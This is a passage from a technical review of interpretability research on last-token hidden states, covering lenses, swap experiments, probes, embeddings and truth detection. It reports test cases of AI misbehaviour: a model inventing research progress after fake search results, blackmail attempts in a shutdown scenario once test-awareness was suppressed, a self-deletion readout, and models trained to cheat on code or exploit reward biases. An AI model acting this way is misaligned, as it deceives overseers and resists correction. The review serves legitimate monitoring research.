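
Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, so that a layer number gives its depth as a percentage. They divide the network into three bands:

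| Band | Approximate layers | Jacobian-lens readout |
|---|---|---|
| Early | below 38 | mostly noise |
| Middle | 38 to 92 | abstract words that often persist over several positions |
| Final | above 92 | the next token |

They drew these boundaries from several measurements. The share of positions where the lens's top tokens include the model's next token is near zero in most early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps at the end. In the early layers, a word stays on top from one position to the next about as often as expected by chance. This persistence peaks in the middle band and falls again at the end.

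These measurements all use the lens, so the early layers could appear empty because the lens fails on them. One experiment partly addresses this without using the lens. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state at that position shifted smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So something does change at this depth, though earlier layers might still hold content that the lens can't decode.

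In an arithmetic example, the number that can be read from the final position depends on the layer. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. At the final position, 21 reaches the top of the readout at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. The researchers then changed each number without using the lens. They averaged the difference between states from prompts with different intermediate values and added it to the state at one layer. Replacing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, replacing 42 only around layer 79, and replacing 49 only near the end. A researcher who read only the last layer would find the next token and might miss that earlier layers at the same position held the two intermediate results.

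The Jacobian lens also leaves most of the state unexplained. In the middle band, about 25 lens directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. So a word's absence from the readout does not show that the model lacks the information.

### Swapping one word's direction for another

To test whether the model uses a word in the readout, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for another word inside the state. Each vocabulary word has a lens direction, the corresponding row of W · J_ℓ. If V is a matrix with the directions for "spider" and "ant" as its columns, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the swap is

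> c = V⁺ h
>
> h′ = h + V (swap(c) − c)

Here c contains two numbers, the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state, and swap(c) exchanges them. The rest of the state does not change. The model normally completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Swapping the two amounts at all positions changed its top answer to 6.

On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the intermediate word for a random one from the same category gave the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model represents the spider before it computes the number of legs. If the swap worked because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

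The researchers also swapped the directions for countries, months, animals and numbers across 16 kinds of question. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China", for example, should make the model answer "Beijing" when asked about the capital and "Chinese" when asked about the language. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and number swaps in none at normal strength. Either the model computes with small numbers elsewhere, or the lens directions for them poorly match the ones it uses.

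Two of the experiments are directly relevant to the plan account. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 normally continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

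In the other experiment, the model read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt then stated that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and to answer with a single letter. At the prompt's last token, the full stop after these instructions, the readout contained "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Swapping the directions for these words between the two versions reversed the answer in both.

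Neither "repeat" nor "switch" is the next token or appears in the reply. The state at the full stop seems to hold a decision that the model later turns into a letter, which a strict next-token account can't easily explain. But the decision is still a plan for the reply, not a judgment about the input. Gurnee and colleagues don't say that they limited the swap to the full stop, so the model may have relied on copies of the decision at other positions. Patching only the full stop would show whether it did.

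Swaps can also show that the model isn't using a word that appears in the readout. Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the question asked for the language of the passage or for a famous author who wrote in it. When the task was to continue the passage, the swap had no effect, and the model kept writing fluent Spanish.

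Models can apparently also use information for a routine task without representing it in a form that the lens can decode. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

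### Unspoken assessments

The readouts that most resemble an assessment come from prompts where the model reacts to something the user hasn't pointed out. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a user mentions having taken Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user has made a request, the readout contains "safe" and "safely" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. The base model, which hasn't been trained as an assistant, gives "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

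They found the same pattern in ten prompts about hazards and nine that mentioned a death in passing. In the trained assistant, words such as "danger" or "grief" tended to rank high during the user's message, but much less so in the base model. Both models produced such words when they replied. Training on replies seems to make the assistant's reaction begin earlier, during the user's message.

This does not yet favor the assessment account over the plan account. A good reply to someone who has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol will contain the word "dangerous", so the readout could reflect words the model plans to use. Seven other prompts illustrate this possibility by asking the model to think of an item and keep it secret for now. The item it later names already tends to rank high in the readout while the model is reading the request.

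Cases in which the readout differs from the reply are more informative. During a test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic. At a position inside those results, the readout included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but the model never mentioned in its reply that anything was wrong. It ignored the results and reported research progress it had invented. The readout describes the input in words that the reply doesn't contain, as the assessment account predicts, although the judgment may still have shaped the reply by making the model leave the results out.

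In another test, the researchers forced the beginning of Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it picked the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" was prominent in the readout right after "Option A" or "Option B". The model went on to argue for the option anyway in 88% of cases. When the forced opening was a factual error, the model defended it only 3% of the time. "BUT" looks like an objection that the model does not voice, though it concerns the model's own reply and not the user's input.

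The hardest readouts to interpret come from a scenario in which the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. At the last position before its reply, the readout contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, so a monitor that treated these words as signs of intent might be mistaken. The words may represent the situation, an option the model is considering, or the kind of story that usually starts this way.

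"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared while the model read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognizing the test had helped prevent blackmail. That is plausible, but removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write the word. Since the model reasons in writing before it acts, the missing words could themselves change its actions. The swap experiments with one-word answers are more convincing because they avoid this problem.

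The lens also picked up traces of deliberately harmful training. In a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared at the start of replies to ordinary programming requests. In another, trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated questions. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. But the signal in the cheating model was already substantial after it was trained on documents about cheating, before it had practiced cheating, so part of the readout may reflect a topic from training rather than an intention in the current chat.

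### False positives and replications

In the sentence-copying experiments, merely mentioning a concept in the prompt brought it to the top of the readout in most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model *not* to think about the concept had about the same effect as mentioning it. So if "forgery" appears in the readout at the last template token, the model may have judged the request to be a forgery, or the user may have written, "This isn't a forgery." Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those reflect noise or content they failed to recognize.

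A test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, measured how well the lens could detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the transcript, but this difference was smaller than the margin set before the test. On matched inputs without hints, the lens scored 0.591, only a little better than guessing, so it did not detect much hidden behavior where there was none. For now, the lens is better for suggesting what a model may be representing than for confirming it.

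The main findings carry over to a larger open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens averaged over 25 prompts. On some of its prompts, though, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate word, so the two are harder to tell apart than in Claude. Qwen's vocabulary also has single tokens for Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These phrases rank high where a text is ambiguous, for example at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," and "song" or "poem" appears in the readout soon after. Steering against them made the model worse at working out what kind of text it was reading. This result is preliminary, and strong steering can damage a model in ways unrelated to ambiguity.

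The Jacobian lens does worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. In the small version, with 124 million parameters, it ranks the model's own next token lower at all 11 layers tested. In the medium version, it ranks the token lower at 22 of 23 layers and about the same at the other (221, versus 220 for the logit lens). Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 doesn't help.

This counts less against the Jacobian lens than it seems to, because Gurnee and colleagues found it the worst of the three at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5 too. The lens also does worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is more troubling because counting later effects ought to help there. But GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well, and neither test covers unspoken intermediate words, which are what the Jacobian lens recovers best in larger models. GPT-2 may be too small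 to have many of them.

### What the averaging favors

It isn't obvious that an average of Jacobians should mean anything, since it may not resemble any of the matrices that went into it. Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1, they write the size of the lens's response as a product of three factors:

> ‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_lag(v) × ρ_context(v)

The factor a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The lag factor is high if the effect points the same way at different later positions, and the context factor is high if the effect is the same across texts. A direction scores well overall only if all three factors are high.

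Ostrow and colleagues tested four open models and found that the leading directions of the averaged Jacobian had higher values of all three factors than random directions. They then trained small transformers on artificial data with three hidden variables and changed one factor at a time. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. They used only one dataset and one layer per open model, and they analyzed the matrix's leading directions, which differ from the directions for individual words.

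The analysis helps explain why topics, moods and running tasks are common in Jacobian-lens readouts while grammar is rare. A word's grammatical role changes from token to token, so its effects tend to cancel in the average. The analysis also suggests that some of the persistence in the middle band comes from the lens's selection. The lens should favor a judgment that holds for a whole request, such as "this is a forgery", provided it affects the output similarly across contexts. A judgment that matters only in an unusual setting could disappear in the average even if the model relies on it.

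### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses can output only single tokens. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and "blackmail" as "black", which could equally be the start of "black hole", so someone has to guess the rest. One of two remedies from Gurnee and colleagues is the template lens, which starts from a list of about 12,700 words. Claude writes short passages that each word would naturally complete, and the average hidden state at the end of those passages becomes the word's template. This recovers "blackmail" directly, but because the templates come from states that are about to produce the word, the lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

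Their oracle lens trains a second model to propose short phrases whose directions together reconstruct the state. At most positions in Haiku 4.5, these phrases look like upcoming text. At full stops, line breaks and the closing tags of messages, they often read like comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing the AI system's deletion, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". Ordinary continuations from the same position contained nothing similar. If this pattern is confirmed, the last instruction token, which is often a full stop, is a more promising place to look for assessments than a token in mid-sentence. However, the phrases come from a trained model, and they account for only 31% of the variation in the states after correcting for how the dimensions vary together.

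*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes Concept Lens, a method that requires less computation. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them into candidate phrases, given the original prompt. It then derives a direction for each candidate from a separate, neutral prompt and compares that direction with the original state. The researchers tested it on five open models, using 2,400 prompts with a known unspoken concept. The version based on the Jacobian lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. A version based on another token-level lens, the R-lens, reached 54.5%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten at least 80% of the time in every model, so the main difficulty is generating the right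 phrase as a candidate.

One Concept Lens example comes close to providing the evidence that the assessment account needs. A model received two versions of a puzzle about ages, one consistent and one with a contradiction, and answered both by saying that Noor is the youngest. Concept Lens returned "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the other, although nothing in the answer indicated a problem. The model processes the puzzle again when it completes the candidate phrases, so it may have detected the contradiction only then. The comparison with the original state guards against this, but showing that the model detected the contradiction when it first processed the puzzle would require an experiment that changed the state.

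## How much of the input can be recovered from the final position

Lenses translate only a small part of a hidden state into words. To find out how much of the input the rest retains, researchers can train probes to recover details that the reply doesn't need. They can also try to rebuild the input from a single state, or replace the whole text with the state and test how well it works as a substitute.

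### Details that nobody asked about

Fedzechkina and colleagues took the first approach in an experiment with yes/no questions about pictures. They used 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each containing three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in various colors, sizes and materials. They took all their measurements at the last template token.

The researchers compared three sources of information at this position:

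- the hidden state at each layer
- the tuned-lens trajectory, meaning the scores that a tuned lens gives "Yes" and "No" at each layer
- the model's final logits, starting with only those for "Yes" and "No" and then adding more tokens

They trained linear probes on each source and tested them on new pictures. The table gives results for one of their three models, Qwen3-VL-8B, which has a few dozen layers. In these results, the probes predict the object named in the question.

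| What the probe reads | Target's color (accuracy) | Target's size (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory for "Yes" and "No" | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits for "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Final logits, one per layer | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
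| Final logits, two per layer | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Final logits, fifteen per layer | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

The hidden state retains a lot of information that isn't needed to answer the question. Probes recovered the target's shape with 100% accuracy but were less accurate on the background. Their counts of the other objects were off by 0.6 on average, and their accuracy on four other background properties was between 65% and 87%, where guessing gives 50%. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the recovery as close to the ceiling, which overstates the background results.

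The logits for "Yes" and "No" contain almost none of this information. They contain a little about the blur and other noise that the researchers added to some pictures. Noise is relevant to the answer because it often made the models switch from "Yes" to "No", but using the logits to estimate the noise level reduced the error only from 1.00 to 0.78.

The probes recovered the target's color as well from a few dozen logits as from the hidden state. Color is an easy case because the question often named it ("yellow sphere"), but the probes also recovered, less accurately, properties that the question didn't mention. A second test used ordinary photographs and tested for the presence of a person when the question was about something else. Accuracy was 94% from the hidden state, 50% (chance) from the top two logits, and 73% from two logits per layer.

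The tuned-lens trajectory consists of two numbers per layer, so a fair comparison uses the same number of final logits, two for each layer. Probes on the final logits were better at identifying the target's color (85% against 62%) and slightly worse at counting the other objects. A user can't see the trajectory, but some companies let users see a few of the final logits. When the researchers limited the probes to the 20 highest logits for each question, accuracy on color was at most 48%, still four times the baseline.

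Even the logits of tokens the model will almost never output reveal a lot about the input. This is because each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's state, with different weights for each token. A few hundred logits therefore give a few hundred measurements of the same vector, and enough of them would determine it. These results don't refute every version of the next-token account, because information in the logits is by definition part of the next-token prediction, even if it has no practical effect on which token the model picks.

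The logits also show that much of this detail reaches the top of the network. Among the hidden states, recovery was always best from an intermediate layer, but it was usually almost as good from the last. But in Kim's small transformer, the identity of the preceding token was largely gone by the last layer, so how much survives depends on the kind of information.

These results are evidence that the hidden state retains information about the input, but they don't show that it represents a judgment of the input. Noise level is the closest to an assessment of the whole picture, and the probes recover it almost perfectly from the hidden state. But noise also changes the answer, so the probes could be detecting either an assessment or a plan for the reply.

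The same problem arises with text. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained classifiers to detect harmful content from the internal computations of Llama-3.2-3B. On one benchmark, a classifier that read only the logits for the first reply token had an F1 score of 83.8 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect). One that combined hidden states from all tokens and layers reached 88.6. The logits probably do well here partly because a model that is about to refuse gives high scores to words like "I" and "Sorry".

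### Rebuilding a text from one vector

Different prompts almost never lead to identical states, but that doesn't mean anyone can read the prompt from the state. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a text a trained decoder can recover from the hidden state at the text's last token. They trained a small adapter network to convert this state into input vectors for a second language model, which then generated a reconstruction of the original text. The texts were Wikipedia passages cut to a fixed number of tokens.

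For 16-token passages, the decoder recovered about half of the tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in individual words ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B, at each model's best layer. The decoder recovered the topic better than the wording, with scores between 0.86 and 0.92. In one example, it turned a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards into a list for the 80th and changed the number of films from 18 to 14.

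Longer passages widen this gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap fell from about 0.60 with 8 tokens to 0.36 with 64, while scores for the topic and the names of people and places fell less. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, overlap was 0.30 at 128 and 256 tokens, but the topic score was at least 0.68.

Some of this success comes from the decoder's familiarity with Wikipedia, where many articles open in the same way. When Zhao and colleagues applied decoders trained on Wikipedia to short medical summaries, the topic score dropped from 0.86 to 0.64 for Mistral-7B and from 0.85 to 0.56 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the decoder's performance collapsed when they paired the states with unrelated texts, so it also relied heavily on the states.

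A state that keeps the topic but loses the details is a poor basis for many judgments. From the state at the end of the sick-note request, a decoder might recover that someone wants a doctor's note but not who is supposed to sign it, the detail that makes the note a forgery. A monitor could still detect the forgery if the model had already classified the request as forgery and stored the result in the state. Otherwise, the state might not retain enough of the text for the monitor to work it out.

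### The last token as a stand-in for the whole text

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. Search engines use embeddings to find passages with similar meanings because they can compare vectors quickly. One way to get an embedding from a language model is to take the hidden state at the text's last token, which treats that hidden state as an overall summary of the text.

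The final hidden state works badly as a sentence embedding on its own. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) attributes this to training, which doesn't teach the model to summarize a sentence at its last token. The three remedies it lists are changing the prompt, fine-tuning the model, and reading a different layer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseEOL*, measured the problem on seven sets of sentence pairs rated by people for similarity. A higher score means that the similarity between embeddings matches the human ratings more closely.

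| Embedding from LLaMA-2-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| State at the last token of the text | 31.88 |
| Average over all the text's tokens | 47.06 |
| State at the last token of a prompt asking for the meaning in one word | 74.88 |
| States from a second copy of the text, placed after the first | 75.17 |
| One-word prompt, averaged over the text in normal and reversed word order | 78.69 |

The raw state at the last token does worst, even though it is the only one that can draw on every word of the text. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. They applied the logit lens to embeddings of a short passage about the logit lens. For one Qwen model, the top tokens included "We", "The" and "I", all of which could begin the next sentence. For Llama and Mistral models, the top tokens were mostly common words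 and punctuation, such as "the", "in" and a comma.

To find where these common tokens come from, the researchers constructed an artificial state whose logits match how often each token occurs in ordinary text. They then broke the unembedding down into separate directions with a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, and removed one direction at a time from the artificial state. The logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed most when they removed directions with very large or very small singular values. Their filter therefore keeps only the directions in between:

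> h′ = V_mid V_midᵀ h

After filtering, the top tokens for the same passage included "Language" and "Lens" for Qwen and "activations" for Llama. The filter also improved embeddings that already used a one-word prompt or a repeated text. Removing half the directions raised average scores on a broad set of 49 tests by 3% to 14%. Removing half the dimensions at random lowered the scores, so the gain doesn't come from a shorter vector.

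This helps explain why probes succeed on the same states that make poor embeddings. An embedding test compares entire vectors, so a strong component that favors common words can make unrelated texts look alike. A probe can learn to ignore that component and use a weaker one. The raw state's low score therefore shows that meaning doesn't dominate the vector, though the vector may still contain it.

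### Prompts that turn the next token into a summary

*Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the one-word prompt. It places the text in a template:

> This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "

The embedding is the state at the final quotation mark, which opens the quotation that the model has to continue. The state still serves to predict the next token, but the prompt makes that token the start of a word that sums up the text, so the model has to work out a summary to predict it.

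The one-word limit matters because without it, the model could begin a longer explanation with "The" or "It means", and the state would again mostly represent a common word. *Token Prepending* (2024) describes the phrase "in one word" as a constraint that stops the model from producing long sentences. Older evidence comes from BERT, which fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Changing one word of a similar template removed the implicit one-word limit, and the score on one similarity test fell from 73.44 to 33.89.

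In the sick-note example, the word after the quotation mark might be "forgery" or "excuse". If it is "forgery", the state at the quotation mark will probably reflect that judgment. But as with a follow-up question from the user, this wouldn't show that the judgment was already present at the last instruction token.

Even with the prompt, the state is an incomplete summary. Lin and colleagues embedded each text a second time with its words in reverse order, and averaged the two embeddings. This raised the score from 74.88 to 78.69, although the reversed text on its own scored only 71.30. They argue that reversing the text lets the model process each word using the words that normally come after it. Combining two different prompts in the normal order helped much less, and sometimes not at all. However, averaging in an embedding of randomly shuffled words also raised the score, to 76.74, so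 about half of the gain doesn't depend on reversing the order.

### Fine-tuning and the choice of layer

Developers can also train a language model to produce good embeddings. The usual method, contrastive learning, gives the model pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, along with texts that don't. If h is the embedding of one text, h⁺ that of its partner and h₁⁻, h₂⁻, … those of the unrelated texts, training minimizes

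> loss = −log [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

where s measures the similarity of two vectors and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when a text is much closer to its partner than to the others. Unlike next-token training, this directly rewards a vector for representing the text as a whole.

In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) used the original models' unembedding to decode embeddings from eight such systems, two of which used only a prompt. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the top tokens included "disease", "birds" and the beginning of "susceptible". The original models' embeddings also decoded to some words related to the text, but most of their top tokens were uninformative, such as "and" and "the".

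Fine-tuning changed the embeddings most along a single direction, the first principal component, which accounts for the most variation among the original embeddings. In most of the fine-tuned models, this component was much smaller. When Nie and colleagues adjusted it by hand in the original embeddings, those embeddings also aligned with key words from the text. Much of the relevant content was therefore already in the original states, and fine-tuning made it more prominent. This fits the finding of Wu, Cui and colleagues, who improved embeddings without training by removing the directions that favor common tokens.

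The simplest remedy is to read an earlier layer. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared embeddings from every layer of three models and found that an intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, by an average of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often about halfway up, where the training signal also gives the most reason to expect information about the whole text. Rep2Text also found that the states of Llama-3.1-8B were easiest to turn back into text at layers 10 to 15 of 32. But the middle isn't always best, since Gemma-7B did best at layer 26 of 28.

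### Averaging over the tokens a model generates

Several hidden states together may be a good summary of the input even if no single state is. Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 picture captions from Wikipedia. They stopped each reply after 128 tokens and compared the model's hidden states with those of a vision model given the actual pictures.

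The comparison doesn't require the two models to use the same kind of vector. It tests whether they agree on which examples are similar. Suppose uᵢ is the language model's vector for caption i, and vᵢ is the vision model's vector for the matching picture. The researchers fill one table with the similarities between captions, Kᵢⱼ = uᵢ · uⱼ, and another with those between pictures, Lᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ. After centering both tables to remove overall averages, they compute

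> agreement = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A score of 1 means that the two models organize the examples in the same way, and unrelated vectors score about 0. This measure is a version of centered kernel alignment, corrected for a bias that inflates scores when vectors are long and examples are few.

The average over all generated tokens scored 0.41, against 0.29 for the best single token and 0.18 for the average over the prompt's tokens. In a separate test, the researchers checked how many of a caption's ten nearest neighbors were also among its picture's ten nearest neighbors. The overlap was 12.1% for the average over generated tokens, 6.2% for the last token of the caption and 2.9% for the last generated token, even though that token's state had the most text to draw on.

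This last result needs careful interpretation because the cut-off often fell mid-sentence, where the 128th state was used to predict an ordinary next word. The experiment didn't test the last generated token of a finished reply.

Averaging can improve a score just by smoothing out noise, so the researchers looked for signs that different tokens hold different information. They split each reply into thirds and found that a mixture of all three parts agreed with the pictures better than any one part. The same was true when they compared the states with embeddings of correct solutions to mathematics and science questions, or of the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Mixing states from three separate replies to the same caption also helped. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pictures so that the captions no longer matched them.

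The generated text also adds information that isn't in the caption. Given a caption about the Poolbeg power station, Qwen3-14B added that the station is in Dublin. Its averaged states therefore reflect the model's knowledge and its reply as well as the input. When Qwen3-14B processed another model's reply, which placed the station in Canada, its states' agreement with the pictures first rose and then fell as more tokens entered the average. Anyone who uses averaged states to monitor a model will have the same difficulty separating what came from the request from what came from the reply.

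The best layer also differs between the prompt and the reply. States at the prompt's tokens agreed best with the pictures at intermediate layers, as in other work on embeddings, but states at generated tokens also agreed well with them in late layers. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

One of their experiments suggests that a state can move towards the content of a scene before the model describes it. They inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a reply, and agreement with the pictures rose sharply during the phrase, though it doesn't mention the scene. Until the phrase's last word, the next token is just as generic, so a strict next-token account has trouble explaining the rise. The rise could reflect preparation for the description that follows, as the plan account predicts, or recall of facts about the scene before there is a plan for what to say.

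## Probes for truth and correctness at different token positions

Truth is a better test of the assessment account than color or topic. The details that probes recover from a hidden state, such as the color of a sphere, are already in the input, but nothing in the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" marks it as false. If a simple probe can classify such sentences as false from a hidden state, even for cities it was not trained on, the model has probably compared the sentences with something it learned in training.

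Research on truth probes often merges two questions. One is whether a statement the model reads is true, and the other is whether the model's own answer is correct. In the second case, the model chose the words itself, so whatever led it to a wrong answer could also lead it to misjudge that answer. (Deception is a separate matter, since a model can be wrong without deceiving anyone.)

### Statements the model reads

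In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote thousands of short statements that are clearly true or false. Some place a city in a country, some translate a Spanish word, and some compare two numbers. Others negate these statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or". They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To find out where a model stores the verdict, they used a prompt with two labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", patched its hidden states into the first run one at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of states had a large effect:

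- states at the name of the city
- states at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it
- states at the colon, the final position of the prompt

The unembedding maps the hidden states at the colon to words like "true" and "TRUE", so these states already represent the coming reply. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the model's assessment of whether the statement is true was represented a few tokens earlier, at the end of the statement.

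They then removed the examples and the question, and recorded the hidden state at the full stop of each statement. True and false statements formed separate clusters. States recorded at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, so all statements ending in "China" were close together whether they were true or not. A full stop has little meaning of its own, which may make the difference between true and false statements easier to see there.

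Their simplest probe uses the difference between two averages:

> θ = (average state of true statements) − (average state of false statements)

A new statement counts as true if its state lies far enough along θ. Probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations in the two larger models. The two topics have almost no words in common, so the probes can't have relied on vocabulary.

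To test whether the models use this direction, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the states at the end of a false statement, without changing any words, and measured the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" at the colon. They did the reverse for true statements. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

> effect = (D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

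An effect of 1 means the model labels the altered false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. All the test statements were Spanish translations.

| Statements used to find θ | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
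| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, not factual | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

This is close to the evidence required to support the assessment account. The labeled examples show that a label comes next, so the model may already be predicting the word "TRUE" at the full stop. But the researchers derived θ from bare statements, where there was no label to predict.

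The results also show that an accurate probe can find a direction with only a small effect. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, classified the translations about as accurately as the difference in averages. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction it found from the city statements had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19.

### The dispute over the last token

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) dispute the assumption that a probe should use the last token to determine whether a statement is true. A model may encode that a statement is false as soon as it processes the deciding word, but this information may not persist to the last token. They also dispute the common assumptions that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction and that labels based on human knowledge match what the model has learned.

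Their datasets therefore contain a third kind of statement, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Neither place exists, so the model can't have learned anything about them. A probe trained only on true and false statements often classifies such statements as true or false with high confidence.

Their own method, sAwMIL, treats a statement as a bag of hidden states, one per token, with a label for the whole bag. To build a probe for true statements, they proceed in three steps:

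1. They fit a classifier that tries to give at least one token in each true statement a high score, and every token in the other statements a low one.
2. They label the highest-scoring tokens in the true statements as positive, but only if these belong to the words that settle the matter, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens count as negative.
3. They train an ordinary linear classifier on these token labels.

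They build probes for false and made-up statements in the same way, then combine all three probes to choose a label. They test 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the range of scores on statements about cities, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Probe | Reading only the last token | Reading every token |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages, trained on the last token | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.31 |
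| sAwMIL, trained on every token | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

On these statements, the last token's hidden state contains the verdict, since sAwMIL does just as well with the last token alone. Training on every token mainly helps to find a better direction. Including made-up statements, the third category, in the training data also matters. A classifier trained only on last-token states, but with made-up statements among its examples, scored at least 0.95 on the same data in nearly every model. The difference in averages was tested on made-up statements but had none in its training data.

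The probe's sharp drop in performance when it reads every token is a different problem. The researchers apply a probe trained on final full stops to words like "the" and "of", then label the sentence by its highest-scoring token. The probe often produces confident scores before the words form a claim, so it responds to something besides truth and is unreliable at positions it wasn't trained on.

The datasets are also poorly suited to testing whether a verdict persists through a longer text, because the deciding words always come at the end. In one example, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad placed a false statement in a text that ended with a question. The difference-in-averages probe correctly labeled the statement false at the full stop, but switched to true with high confidence at the final question mark. This is a single case in one model, but a user's message often continues after a claim, so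 the last instruction token may be a worse place to look for a verdict on the claim than the end of the claim.

The best position can also vary within a model. Marks and Tegmark found that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 gathered information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. The critique is therefore right in its broader point that nobody knows in advance which token to read.

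### The model's own answers

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) studied the second question, whether a probe can detect that the model's own answer is wrong. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. The researchers labeled each answer as correct or incorrect and trained linear probes to predict the label from the hidden state at a single token.

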